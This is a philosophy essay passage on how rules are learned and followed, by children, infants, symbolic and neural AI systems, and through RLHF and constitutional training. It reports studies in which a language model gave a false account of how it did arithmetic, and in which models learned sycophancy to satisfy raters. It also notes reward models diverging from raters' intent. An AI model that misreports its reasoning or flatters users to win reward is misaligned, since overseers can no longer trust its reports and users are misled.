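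Dutilh Novaes finds the origins of this practice in ancient Greece. In Plato's dialogues, Socrates derives a contradiction from what the other person has admitted. Aristotle's *Topics* gives advice to the questioner and the answerer in such debates, and his theory of the syllogism in the *Prior Analytics* grew out of the same setting. Later, mathematicians could write proofs on their own because they had learned to anticipate an opponent's objections, and on this view Skeptic's role thereby became part of the method.

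This is probably the best historical support for explanatory priority, though debate can't have been enough. The ancient Chinese also had a lively tradition of argument, but it produced nothing much like Euclid. Debaters also need some ability to infer before they start, as we would expect from the adoption problem. Someone who couldn't see that a greenhouse full of cotton counts against "no cotton grows in England" could not take either role in a debate.

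The account also doesn't support constitutive priority. It explains why debaters came to demand necessary steps, but when a step is necessary, Skeptic fails to find a counterexample because none exists. If he missed a counterexample because he was tired or had never heard of greenhouses, the step would still be bad.

### Children who correct a puppet

On Brandom's account, people must treat actions as correct or incorrect before they can state any rules, and very young children seem to do this. In 2008 the psychologists Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello had an adult teach 2- and 3-year-olds a simple new game. A puppet then asked to join in and did something that was a mistake in the game. In a control condition, the puppet did the same thing in a context where it wasn't a mistake.

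Children in both age groups protested, criticised or tried to teach the puppet more often when it had made a mistake, and the 3-year-olds did so more explicitly. They minded the action much less in the control condition, so they can't simply have disliked it. Children outside Europe also enforce rules. Patricia Kanngiesser and colleagues published a study in 2022 in which 376 children aged 5 to 8 in eight societies learned a sorting game and then watched another child sort by a different rule. Children in all eight societies stepped in to correct the other child, although how often and in what style varied.

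These results show that children enforce the rules of games from an early age, but no one has shown that they learn to infer in the same way. Other results suggest that children do not learn all of the practice from others. In 2016 Marco Schmidt and colleagues reported that 3-year-olds would protest on behalf of a supposed rule after seeing an adult perform an action once, without any teaching or sign that a rule existed. Corrections from adults can hardly have given the children that rule. Children seem to expect that there is a right way to do things, and the people around them then teach them what it is.

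### Infants who seem to reason by elimination

The most direct evidence against a purely social explanation comes from infants who are too young to correct anybody. In *Precursors of logical reasoning in preverbal human infants* (2018), Cesana-Arlotti, Martín and colleagues showed 12- and 19-month-olds short animated films. Two objects with identical tops, such as a snake and a ball, disappear behind a screen. A cup scoops up one of them, leaving only the object's top visible. Then the snake comes out from behind the screen and goes back. An adult concludes that the ball is in the cup.

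At the end, either the snake comes out again or the ball does, which ought to be impossible if the ball is in the cup. Infants usually look longer at events they don't expect. The twenty-four 12-month-olds who saw this version looked at the impossible ending for 6.1 seconds on average and at the possible one for 4.2. When the snake first came out, their pupils widened more than those of infants who had already seen which object went into the cup. They also shifted their gaze from the snake to the cup in 71 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent for the other infants.

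Halberda (2018), in *Logic in babies*, welcomed this as the earliest known foundation of our ability to reason logically. Jasbi, Bohn and colleagues (2019), in *Comment on Cesana-Arlotti et al. (2018)*, replied that infants could produce the same results by keeping track of objects. On this account, an infant remembers that there is one snake and one ball. Once the snake turns up behind the screen, she matches the remaining object to the remaining place. She never considers that the snake might be in the cup, so she doesn't have to rule it out. Jasbi and colleagues added that the difference in gaze shifts was not significant for the youngest infants taken alone.

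In *The development of reasoning by exclusion in infancy*, Feiman, Mody and Carey (2022) used a task that infants can't solve by this kind of matching. An experimenter hid a ball in one of two buckets, showed the child that one bucket was empty, and invited the child to find the ball. The 14-month-olds chose the right bucket in 44 per cent of trials and the 17-month-olds in 51 per cent, which is no better than guessing. In an earlier study, 23-month-olds chose correctly in 79 per cent. When the experimenter drew attention to both buckets before the search, the 17-month-olds succeeded, but 15-month-olds still failed. Infants succeeded at similar ages when they had to work out which of two blocks made a toy light up.

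Reasoning by elimination requires both ruling out one option and becoming more confident of what remains. In a harder version of the cup task, an experimenter hides one sticker in one pair of cups and another sticker in a second pair, then shows that one cup is empty. The other cup in that pair must have a sticker, while each cup in the second pair has only an even chance of having one. Feiman and colleagues report that the youngest children almost never chose the empty cup, but they chose the certain cup no more often than expected by chance.

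Feiman and colleagues leave open whether the younger infants can reason by elimination but find these tasks too demanding in other ways, or whether they succeed with the snake and the ball in some simpler way. Cesana-Arlotti, Kovács and Téglás (2020), in *Infants recruit logic to learn about the social world*, tried to show that infants can at least put the conclusion to further use. Twenty-four 14-month-olds watched a hand repeatedly choose a toy car over a ball. Both toys then went behind screens, with only their identical tops showing, and the ball briefly came into view. The infants looked for 10 seconds when the hand next reached for the ball, and for 6.9 seconds when it reached for the other toy. They seem to have worked out where the car was and expected the hand to go there.

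This goes beyond what Brandom's parrot does with the word for cold, because the infant uses one conclusion to reach another. But it doesn't rule out the matching explanation, since an infant who found the car by matching could have the same expectation.

Studies of animals provide stronger evidence that some of this ability needs neither language nor teaching. An experimenter hid food in one of two cups and showed chimpanzees, gorillas and bonobos the empty one. They chose the other cup almost every time, from the first trial. Some parrots and elephants can do this too. It is more doubtful that animals are confident in the remaining option. In another study that Feiman and colleagues describe, an object was behind one of three screens. After finding nothing behind two of them, children of about 5 hurried to the third, while dogs slowed down, as if they were losing hope.

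### From elimination to the word "or"

If children can reason by elimination before they understand "or", they may learn the word by connecting it with something they already do. In *Logical thought and logical words* (2026), twenty-four 3-year-olds first watched a cup scoop up a hidden object, as in the infant studies, and said what was in it, correctly in 88 per cent of trials. They then heard sentences such as "The object is the car or the ball", when the object could have been any of three, and used what they saw to work out which it was. Another twenty-four children did the same sentence task after a warm-up in which they could see what was in the cup.

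The children who had practised elimination named one of the two objects in the sentence 89 per cent of the time. The others did so 75 per cent of the time, not reliably better than the 67 per cent they would get by guessing among three objects. Once children had narrowed the choice to those two objects, both groups ruled out the wrong one about equally well. The groups were small, and the practice may only have taught the children what kind of game they were playing. But the result suggests that an ability children have without the word helps them understand it.

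This counts against the strongest form of explanatory priority, the view that people owe their whole grasp of logic to social practice. It fits Peirce's account better than Brandom's, because Peirce's habits of inference can belong to a single nervous system. The word "or" lets a child take the alternatives from what someone tells her, as well as from what she has seen. She then has to rely on another person's words, which Luria's villager refused to do. Ruling out an option seems to come before language, but explicit formal reasoning, in which people accept premises for the sake of argument and allow no exceptions to "all", does look taught and social.

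Brandom could reply that infants and apes are not inferring, because they can't give reasons. But that would make it true by definition that inference depends on a practice of giving reasons, and no experiment with infants could count for or against it.

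## How machines learn a rule from examples

It is hard to tell which of a child's abilities are inborn and which were taught by other people. Engineers know what they built into a machine and which examples they gave it, so they can study more directly how a learner gets from finitely many examples to a rule. The two main ways to give a machine a rule are to write it down as instructions, or to show the machine many correct answers and let a training procedure adjust it until it reproduces them.

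### Writing the rules down

From the 1950s to the 1980s, many leading AI researchers wrote the rules down, an approach now called symbolic AI. Its best-known products were expert systems. To build one, programmers interviewed specialists, turned their answers into if-then rules, and added a program that drew conclusions from them. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, used several hundred such rules to identify the bacteria behind serious infections. According to one rule, if an organism is rod-shaped, stains gram-negative and grows without oxygen, there is some evidence that it is *Bacteroides*.

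To use this rule, somebody has to look down a microscope and decide whether the stain is pink enough to count as gram-negative. MYCIN couldn't do this, so a doctor typed in the answer. The machine contained a statement of the rule, but applying it still depended partly on the people in the laboratory.

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus raised this kind of objection in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), drawing partly on Wittgenstein. Anyone who applies a rule has to recognise which features of the situation matter. If a programmer writes a second rule for recognising them, the machine has to apply that rule too. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described a learner driver whose instructor tells him to change into second gear when the speedometer reaches ten miles an hour. An experienced driver goes by the sound and feel of the engine, and changes gear earlier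 or later on a hill. She probably can't say what rule she follows. If pressed, she may give the rule she learned as a beginner and no longer uses.

In the early 1970s, the British sociologist Harry Collins found a similar gap among scientists when he studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. None of them got one working from written descriptions alone. The laboratories that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. In *Artificial Experts* (1990), Collins argued that machines seem to have expertise because their users supply what is missing. A calculator converts 5 feet 9 inches to 175.26 centimetres, but a user of that height will tell people she is about 175, because she knows that nobody measures height to a tenth of a millimetre.

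Collins's version is closer to the pragmatist account because the calculator's user has learned from other people how precisely to state a height. Dreyfus's driver could have learned the sound of the engine while driving alone.

Neither argument shows that a machine can't apply rules at all. A computer doesn't need a further rule for each of its instructions, because its circuits carry them out, so Carroll's regress never starts. MYCIN drew its conclusions without trouble but couldn't recognise cases. Symbolic programs do well when people have already put the cases into symbols, as in chess or on a tax form.

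It is also hard to write down which facts are relevant. A robot that fetches a cup of coffee should expect the coffee to move with the cup and the walls to stay the same colour, and the list of things it would have to be told seems endless. AI researchers call this the frame problem. In *Pragmatist Intelligence*, Bikić and Mukherjee (2024) connect it with the impracticality of writing out every rule a symbolic system needs.

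Even where the circuits do carry out a rule, they don't determine what the machine ought to do. Floyd (2019), in *Teaching and Learning with Wittgenstein and Turing*, argues that Wittgenstein's remarks about machines in §§193–4 were a response to Alan Turing, after the two discussed the subject in 1937. Turing had analysed calculation by describing a person who carries out simple instructions step by step, without thought. Wittgenstein later wrote of Turing's machines, "These are humans who calculate." On Floyd's reading, Wittgenstein was not objecting to mechanical rules when he warned against thinking that a machine's movements are in it from the start.

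### Holmes and the formalists

*Getting Past Logic* (Grant and Wischik, 2020) compares traditional programming with legal formalism, the view that the correct decision in a case follows by logic from the legal rules and the facts. People associate this view with Christopher Columbus Langdell, the dean of Harvard Law School in the late nineteenth century, though he may have been less of a formalist than his critics claimed. If formalism is right, a mistaken judgment contains a mistaken step, which a later court can find much as a programmer finds a bug.

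Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., a judge who had belonged to the same discussion club as Peirce, rejected this view. He accepted that lawyers use logic but denied that logic alone drove the law's development. He mocked people who thought a dissenting judgment meant that one side had got its sums wrong. In 1905 the Supreme Court struck down a New York law that limited bakers to sixty hours of work a week, on the ground that it interfered with freedom of contract. Holmes dissented, writing that "General propositions do not decide concrete cases." A judge can believe in freedom of contract and still have to decide whether it rules out this particular limit.

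Grant and Wischik think computing left formalism behind when programmers turned to machine learning. The programmer now assembles examples and chooses a training method, usually gradient descent, which changes millions of numbers a little at a time to reduce the machine's errors. The source code doesn't contain these numbers, so nobody can explain the machine's decisions by reading it. Grant and Wischik think studying the numbers themselves is equally futile, and compare it to explaining a judge's decision from recordings of her brain waves. In their view, people can only test what the machine does.

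The comparison with judges works well for the move from past cases to new ones, but less well for what judges do next, because they publish reasons that later courts can cite, narrow or overrule. The claim that it is futile to look inside a network now seems too strong, because researchers have since worked out how some small networks calculate.

### Quus as a learning problem

The idea of training a machine is about as old as the computer. In 1950, Turing suggested building a machine that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, in a passage Buckner quotes in *Moderate Empiricism and Machine Learning*. A few years later the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, which learned to recognise shapes. An essay in Glass Bead describes his dispute with Marvin Minsky, a leading supporter of the symbolic approach, as one between deduction and statistical induction.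 Modern neural networks descend from the perceptron. A network is in effect a very long formula, and training adjusts the numbers in it, called weights.

Suppose engineers train a network to add by giving it every ordered pair of numbers from 0 to 56, with the answers. There are 57 × 57 = 3,249 pairs, and plus and quus agree on all of them. A network that computed quus would make no errors on these examples, so further training would have no error to reduce.

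Many other functions fit the examples as well as plus and quus do. Even if the engineers care only about numbers below 100, there are 10,000 pairs, and 6,751 of them are not among the examples. If the answer for each of these pairs can be any whole number from 0 to 198, then 199^6,751 different functions fit the examples. That number has more than 15,000 digits.

Shorter lists also fit more than one rule. Ghojogh and Ghojogh (2026), in *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following*, ask what comes after 2, 4, 8. The next number is 16 if the rule is to double the last number, and 10 if the rule is to add 2 and 4 alternately. It is 7004 if the nth number is 1165n³ − 6989n² + 12814n − 6988, which also gives 2, 4 and 8 for the first three.

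What a machine answers at 68 + 57 therefore depends on how engineers built it. Here are four simple learners that all get the 3,249 examples right:

| How the learner treats a new sum | Its answer to 68 + 57 |
|---|---|
| It looks the pair up in a table of the examples | None |
| It copies the answer to the nearest example, 56 + 56 | 112 |
| It multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results; the examples fix both weights at 1 | 125 |
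| It does the same, but its designers made it answer 5 if either number is above 56 | 5 |

Small decisions about a network's design can matter just as much. If engineers give it one output for each answer in the examples, from 0 to 112, it can answer 5 but not 125. If they give it a separate input for each number, the input for 68 is never active during training, so nothing the network learns from the examples affects how it treats 68. Its answer will depend largely on its starting weights.

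The engineers could rule out quus by adding the example 60 + 60 = 120, but a rival rule built like skaddition would still fit the longer list.

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply Kripke's puzzle to language models, which are networks that learn to predict text. The models they tested added numbers almost perfectly when the numbers were as long as those in their training, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Barman and colleagues also examined six remedies from earlier research. Many of these extended the range of lengths a model could handle, some considerably, but accuracy still collapsed beyond that range.

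People also make more mistakes with longer numbers. But someone who knows how to carry will usually get most of the digits right, and the mistakes increase gradually. The sudden collapse suggests that the models had learned something that worked only for familiar lengths. (A language model that can call a calculator program may avoid the collapse, because a programmer has written down the rule for the calculator.)

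Barman and colleagues also argue that no finite set of right answers shows that a model has acquired a rule. This is true, but it also applies to the tests they recommend, and it is equally true of people. In one of those tests, a model writes a general formula for a word problem and then applies it to new numbers. The test is still useful because it checks separately whether a model can state a rule and whether it can apply the rule it has stated.

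### Why every learner needs a bias

Computer scientists use the term "inductive bias" for whatever makes a learner extend its examples in one way rather than another. "Bias" here doesn't imply prejudice or error. The table's multiply-and-add learner has a strong inductive bias because it can't represent quus. According to *Solomonoff induction* (2026), every learning method, including neural networks, must have restrictive biases.

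*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) calls it misleading to explain the success of neural networks by theorems showing that a large enough network can approximate almost any function, because the same is true of methods as crude as drawing a histogram. A network that can approximate any function can approximate both quus and addition, so something else must make it favour addition. The paper cites a proof that may be part of the answer. In a wide network, functions that a much narrower network could also compute take up a disproportionately large share of the possible weight settings. Other things being equal, training is therefore more likely to arrive at a simple function than a complicated one.

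Jones cited simplicity as a reason for thinking she had meant plus, but that could not answer Kripke's sceptic. Here simplicity is instead a cause of what the network does. The network needs no reason to prefer simple functions if most of the settings that fit its examples compute simple functions anyway.

Children seem to need biases as well. When an adult points at a rabbit and says a new word, the word could mean the rabbit, its ears or its colour. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) lists several biases that psychologists have proposed to explain how children choose between such meanings. For example, children may assume that a new word names a whole object rather than a part of it, or that it applies to other things with the same shape.

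Engineers can also build in a bias on purpose. Lewis, Ghani and colleagues (2025), in *Filter Equivariant Functions*, show how much a suitable one can achieve. Suppose a machine knows only that reversing the list [2, 3] gives [3, 2], and has to reverse [2, 4, 3]. A quus-like function might leave the longer list as it was. Lewis and colleagues rule this out with two requirements:

- Replacing the items on a list with other items must not change how the function rearranges them.
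- Removing an item before applying the function must give the same result as removing it afterwards.

The function swaps 2 and 3, so by the first requirement it swaps any pair. The second requires that removing 4 from the answer leaves [3, 2], removing 2 leaves [3, 4], and removing 3 leaves [4, 2]. Only [3, 4, 2] passes all three tests. The same reasoning works for a list of any length, so a single example settles infinitely many cases. But Lewis and colleagues admit that a sceptic could question the requirements themselves.

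An inductive bias explains how a machine will answer 68 + 57, but not which answer is correct. If the engineers who supplied the 3,249 examples had meant quus, the third learner in the table would still have answered 125, and its bias would have explained that answer just as well, even though the answer would have been wrong. This is the error problem again, since a bias is a disposition to answer in a certain way.

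The standard for continuing a series correctly usually comes from a method's designers. For example, Ghojogh and Ghojogh propose a method called Wittgenstein's Rule Following, which continues a series of datasets by favouring candidates that keep up the trend and resemble the earlier datasets. They decide how much each consideration counts. They mention correction and shared practice when they explain Wittgenstein, but nobody corrects the method's answers.

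The American philosopher Nelson Goodman offered a more thoroughly pragmatist standard in 1955. In a passage that *Five Philosophy Papers Everyone* Should Read* quotes, he says that rules of induction are valid "if they accurately codify accepted inductive practice". On this view, the right bias for a machine is the one that matches how people already extend their examples. This explains why engineers who train a network to add would count an answer of 5 as a failure. The standard is less convincing in general, because many people expect a coin to come up tails after a run of heads, and a machine that matched them would make the same mistake.

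### A network that adds by turning

Researchers can sometimes study a network's weights to find out which function it has learned. The best-known case involves modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock, because the count starts again at twelve. On a clock with 113 hours, 68 + 57 is 12, because 125 is 12 more than 113.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to add on this clock. They trained it on a random 30 per cent of the 12,769 (113 × 113) pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. The network soon got all its training pairs right but did badly on the others, because it had only memorised answers. After about 10,000 rounds of training, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this late improvement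 "grokking".

One network fitted the same examples perfectly in two different ways, first mostly by memory and later by adding. The training method explains the change, since the examples fit both ways equally well. Training included weight decay, which steadily pushes every weight towards zero. A memorised table needs many large weights and the general method needs fewer, so weight decay gradually removed the memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking when they trained without weight decay or a similar restraint.

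They also worked out how the network adds. It treats each number as a turn around a circle. In the simplest version, 68 is 68/113 of a full turn and 57 is 57/113. Together they make 125/113, which is a full turn plus 12/113, the position of 12.

The actual network used five such circles, on which each number lies 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times as far round. On the first circle, ignoring full turns, 68 is at 48/113 and 57 is at 7/113. These add up to 55/113, the position of 12. But 4 is at 56/113, so this circle hardly distinguishes 4 from the right answer. On the second circle, 4 and 12 are almost opposite each other. When the network combines all five circles, 12 clearly scores highest.

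It works with the sines and cosines of the angles and combines them by formulas found in any trigonometry textbook. For numbers a and b, and an angle w that depends on the circle:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The network then gives every possible answer c a score that is roughly a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five circles. The cosine is largest when the angle is zero, so the c that equals a + b on the clock gets the highest score. To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed the five circles' frequencies from the network's calculations, and it did no better than chance. When they removed all the other frequencies instead, it did slightly better than the original network.

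The network had an easier task than Jones. Each number belongs to 225 of the pairs, so it appeared in nearly seventy training examples on average, whereas Jones had never added any number above 56. The network also has inputs only for the numbers 0 to 112, so the researchers could test it on every pair, which nobody can do with a person adding ordinary numbers.

Later research has found the same method in quite different networks. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), a network that adds numbers shown as pictures also uses repeating patterns and the trigonometric formulas. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that a network can multiply on a clock by turning multiplication into addition. On a clock with 7 hours, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so adding the exponents gives their product, 3⁵, which is 5 on this clock. Multiplying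 directly gives the same answer, since 2 × 6 is 12, which is 5 more than 7.

However, networks that give the same answers can work differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which networks learned qualitatively different methods for modular addition when the training settings were changed. This supports Stephen Turner's doubt that people who perform alike must share something underneath.

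### A bag of heuristics

Large language models learn arithmetic from text that is mostly about other things. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined four of these models, mainly Llama3-8B, to find out whether they use a general method, as children do when they add in columns, or remember the answers. The paper concluded that the models instead rely on a "bag of heuristics".

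When the network calculates 226 − 68, it combines the effects of many units, called neurons. One neuron is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it makes every number in that range a little more likely. Others respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. Many of these neurons each make 158 slightly more likely, and together they make it the most likely answer, though none of them identifies it alone.

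Nikankin and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, roughly 1.5 per cent of each layer, to account for most of the model's success. They could match 91 per cent of these neurons to a pattern that people can recognise. They then switched off all the neurons for one pattern at a time. On problems that fitted the pattern, accuracy started at 95 per cent and fell by an average of 29 percentage points. It usually fell less on other problems. The model could often still answer because the neurons for the other patterns remained active.

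The model can get a sum wrong even when many heuristics apply to it. On average, slightly more heuristics applied to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right, contrary to the expectation that errors might occur where too few applied. But on the problems it got wrong, the heuristics supported the correct answer less strongly.

These results are limited because the models read a number such as 226 as a single symbol, while column addition requires separate digits. A model that reads one digit at a time might learn a more general method. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) says that a unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic "remains open".

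### What a model says about its own method

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Part of the network estimates the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives roughly 92. Another part determines that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The model answers 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

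When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, its answer was that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, as schools teach. But the researchers found the same two paths at work as before and no sign of carrying. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text. It learned to add through a separate process, using whatever method training happened to produce.

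People also misreport how they reach their conclusions. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who had to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair on the far right, but they said they chose it for its quality, and almost all denied that its position had made any difference.

The model's explanation is a good justification of its answer, because carrying the 1 shows that 95 is right. On Brandom's account, someone who asks Omar how he knows that porpoises are mammals wants this kind of justification. They want to know what entitles him to the claim, not what happened in his brain. But the researchers had asked how the model got its answer, and as a report of that, the explanation was false. This matters in practice because someone who believed the report would expect the model to handle new sums as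 a person who carries would.

The part of the network that adds 6 and 9 is also used when no one has asked for a sum. Lindsey and colleagues found it active when the model was completing a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 was published in 1959 + 36, or 1995. When they replaced this part with one for adding 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. The model had learned an ability that it could use in unfamiliar settings, which is much of what Dreyfus found missing from written rules.

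The researchers traced the calculation in a simplified copy of the model, then tested their conclusions by changing the original. They say their method gives them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

### Rule-like behaviour without a rule-statement

These studies support the pragmatist view that rule-like behaviour does not need a stored statement of the rule. Nobody gave Nanda's network a formula for addition, and it doesn't look one up. The network doesn't have to read or interpret its weights, any more than a calculator interprets its circuits, so there is no regress. The researchers were able to write down what the weights do, which could be taken to mean that the weights amount to a formula, but this shows at most that the network contains a procedure that people can afterwards state as a rule. Peirce's leading principles similarly describe habits that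 people already have.

These results support the social part of the account much less well. The small network learned without contact with other adders, and the closest thing to an objection during training was a program that measured each error and adjusted the weights. Glass Bead points out that people still affect how a network learns through their choice of examples, error-correction technique and output labels. Here, the researchers chose a clock with 113 hours, calculated the right answers and applied weight decay. After that, the network learned without anything further from a community.

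The labels matter more to what counts as correct. The network's 12 is the right answer to 68 + 57 only because the researchers meant addition on their clock. If they had meant ordinary addition, the same turns around the circles would have produced a wrong answer. Bikić and Mukherjee make a similar point about pigeons that scientists trained to pick out images of breast cancer. The birds had no idea what a diagnosis is, and the scientists' standards determined whether they were right. So a machine can acquire a procedure without taking part in a practice, but that doesn't show that the standard for judging it is independent of practice. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) goes further and denies that a machine which matches the patterns of arithmetic is thereby following a rule.

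Language models are more closely connected to human practice than the small network is, because they learn from text in which people explain things and correct one another. In Claude's case, this seems to have influenced how the model described addition more than how it added. It had learned the school explanation of carrying, but it used a different method to get the answer.

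## How correction sets the standard for a machine

The researchers who trained a network to do clock arithmetic could give it the right answer to every sum. Nobody can do this for most of what people ask of language models. A letter of condolence has no single right answer, and people can often recognise a good explanation that they couldn't have written. So engineers also train models on judgements of their own output. These judgements can come from people, other machines or programs that check proofs.

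### Ratings from people

*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa 2024) describes the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rank several answers to the same prompt. Engineers train a second network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers people preferred. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

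In training the reward model, engineers try to reduce its error, which for each pair of answers is

−ln σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer))

Here r is the score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) maps any number to one between 0 and 1. If the reward model gives the preferred answer 2 points and the other answer 1, the difference is 1, σ(1) is 0.73 and the error is 0.31. If it reverses the scores, the difference is −1, σ(−1) is 0.27 and the error is 1.31. Training therefore pushes the scores towards the rater's order. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same error as 2 and 1, because the formula uses only the difference. The reward model learns which of two answers people prefer, and the formula does not depend on whether either answer is true.

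The last stage of training rewards the language model for answers that the reward model scores highly, but penalizes it for moving away from how it answered before this stage. The penalty limits how far it can drift towards answers that score well for reasons no rater had in mind. Such answers exist because the reward model was trained on only finitely many comparisons. Its scores may match the raters' judgments on all of these and diverge from them on new answers, as quus diverges from plus.

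The raters make mistakes too. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people, and reward models trained on their choices, sometimes rated a well-written answer that agreed with the user above a correct one, so a model can meet the raters' standard by flattering people.

Arai and Tsugawa accept that people's feedback settles what is correct for a conversational model, and they propose a consensus theory of truth for such models. They point out that if someone changed "apples are red" to "apples are rainbow-coloured" throughout the training text, the model would probably say that apples are rainbow-coloured. Raters who consistently marked down ethical answers would probably get unethical ones. The theory describes well how people control what a model says, but it is less convincing as a theory of truth. The apples would still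 be red, and a rater could check this by looking at some. Because the theory lets raters decide what is correct, it has the same weakness as authority priority for a whole community.

### Written principles

Human raters are slow and expensive, so companies also let models do some of the rating. In 2022 Anthropic published a method called constitutional AI, in which people supply rule-statements in ordinary English, such as a principle to choose the less harmful answer, and a model has to apply them when it compares answers. The model's choices then train the reward model.

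In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, Luxi He and colleagues (2025) had a panel of language models act as judges, applying principles to 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They found that different judges read the same principle differently. Suppose a principle forbids helping with crime, and someone asks how to open a lock without its key. Two judges could both understand every word of the principle and still disagree about what it covers. One may take it to cover anything a burglar could use, and the other may take it to cover only requests that show a criminal purpose.

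Courts have the same problem, but they also have appeals, which He and colleagues say AI training lacks. The researchers tried two remedies from the law. They rewrote ambiguous principles, as a legislature might amend an unclear statute, and told the judges how to interpret the principles, as canons of construction guide a court. Both made the verdicts more consistent.

This improvement is compatible with the regress of interpretations. A canon of construction is one more statement that a judge has to apply, but the regress shows only that statements alone can't determine how to apply a rule. The judging models already had a trained way of responding to instructions, so a clearer instruction could help them, as a clearer signpost helps a walker who already follows signposts. More consistent verdicts may still be wrong, because a panel of similar models could share a misreading.

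In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic generally favours good judgement over strict rules. It grants that rules are predictable and make violations easier to identify and manipulation harder. But rules don't cover every situation, and following one rigidly can defeat its purpose. Anthropic gives the example of a rule always to recommend professional help when someone discusses an emotional topic. A model that learned to follow this rule even when it didn't help the person might generalise badly and come to put protecting itself before helping people. Anthropic does keep a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make weapons that could cause mass casualties. Where the constitution is unclear, Anthropic asks the model to choose the reading that makes the document most coherent, given the company's explanations and its views about particular cases.

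Holmes would have agreed with much of this. But a model's judgement comes from its training, and nobody can tell from the constitution alone how the model will apply it. Anthropic's staff test the model and train it further when they think it has gone wrong, so their corrections do much to determine what the constitution requires in practice. The text still matters because other people can hold the staff to it, and Brandom values "if" sentences for the same reason. A user who is needlessly refused, for example, can cite the constitution to argue that the company trained the model wrongly.

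### Conventions among machines

Lewis's sexton and Paul Revere could settle on a code because both wanted the warning to match the route. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli, 2025) tested whether language models would settle on names in a similar way. The researchers ran a game with groups of two dozen or more copies of a model. In each round, a program paired the copies at random, and each copy picked a name from a short list. Both gained points if they picked the same name and lost points if they didn't. Each copy could see only its own recent rounds, and nobody told it that it belonged to a larger group.

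The groups settled on a single name without central direction. Some names won more often than others, even when individual copies had shown no preference between them. The researchers then added agents that always picked a rival name, and once there were enough of these agents, the whole group switched to it.

This is good evidence that conventions can arise among machines without anyone stating them. But the researchers set the standard by telling the models that they would score by matching. When a minority overturned the established name, it did so without showing that the old name was mistaken. That is fine for arbitrary names, which are right only because people agree on them. But if the models had been doing sums, and a stubborn minority had led them all to answer that 68 + 57 is 5, they would all have been wrong. Also, a model that picked the wrong name lost points, but no other model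 rebuked it for the mistake.

Raphael Köster and colleagues studied punishment among much simpler agents in *Spurious Normativity Enhances Learning of Compliance and Enforcement Behavior in Artificial Agents* (2022). These agents learned by reward alone in a simulated field of berries. One kind of berry was poisonous, but its harm was delayed, so the agents had trouble working out what had hurt them. In some groups, eating this berry was also taboo. Any agent that ate it was marked, and other agents gained points for punishing marked agents and lost points for punishing unmarked ones. These groups got better at avoiding the poison. Adding a second taboo, on a harmless berry, improved the agents' overall results further because it gave them more practice in punishing. The agents learned to respect a taboo only after others had learned to enforce it.

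Machines can therefore learn to enforce even an arbitrary rule. But the researchers chose the taboos, and their program marked every offender without error. A visitor to Brandom's hut who is wrongly punished can show the crowd the leaf they missed. The machine agents couldn't contest a punishment, so nothing in their practice distinguished an offence from whatever the others punished.

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, report a case closer to that of the islander who corrects her own tally. They trained pairs of agents that had no human language and could send each other only seven signals. When the environment also echoed each agent's message back to it, the agents learned to detect when the echo differed from the message they had selected, and to respond. This is a simple form of self-correction, but it depends on a reward for coordinating that the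 researchers supplied.

Machines also affect conventions among people. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, cite an estimate that language models had processed at least 13.5 per cent of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. According to a preprint they also cite, words typical of language models have become more common in people's unscripted speech. Liapis and Panagopoulos distinguish such a regularity from a norm and don't think a machine's phrasing has any authority of its own. But people may adopt it and come to expect it of others. Raters who are used to it may then reward models for it, so part of their standard would come from the machines they are correcting.

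### Proof checkers

A proof assistant such as Lean checks proofs by fixed rules, so taste plays no part in its verdicts. A mathematician or a machine writes a statement and its proof in Lean's formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows the rules. Engineers can train a model by rewarding it for proofs that pass. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof this way, and in 2024 the system solved three of that year's six International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

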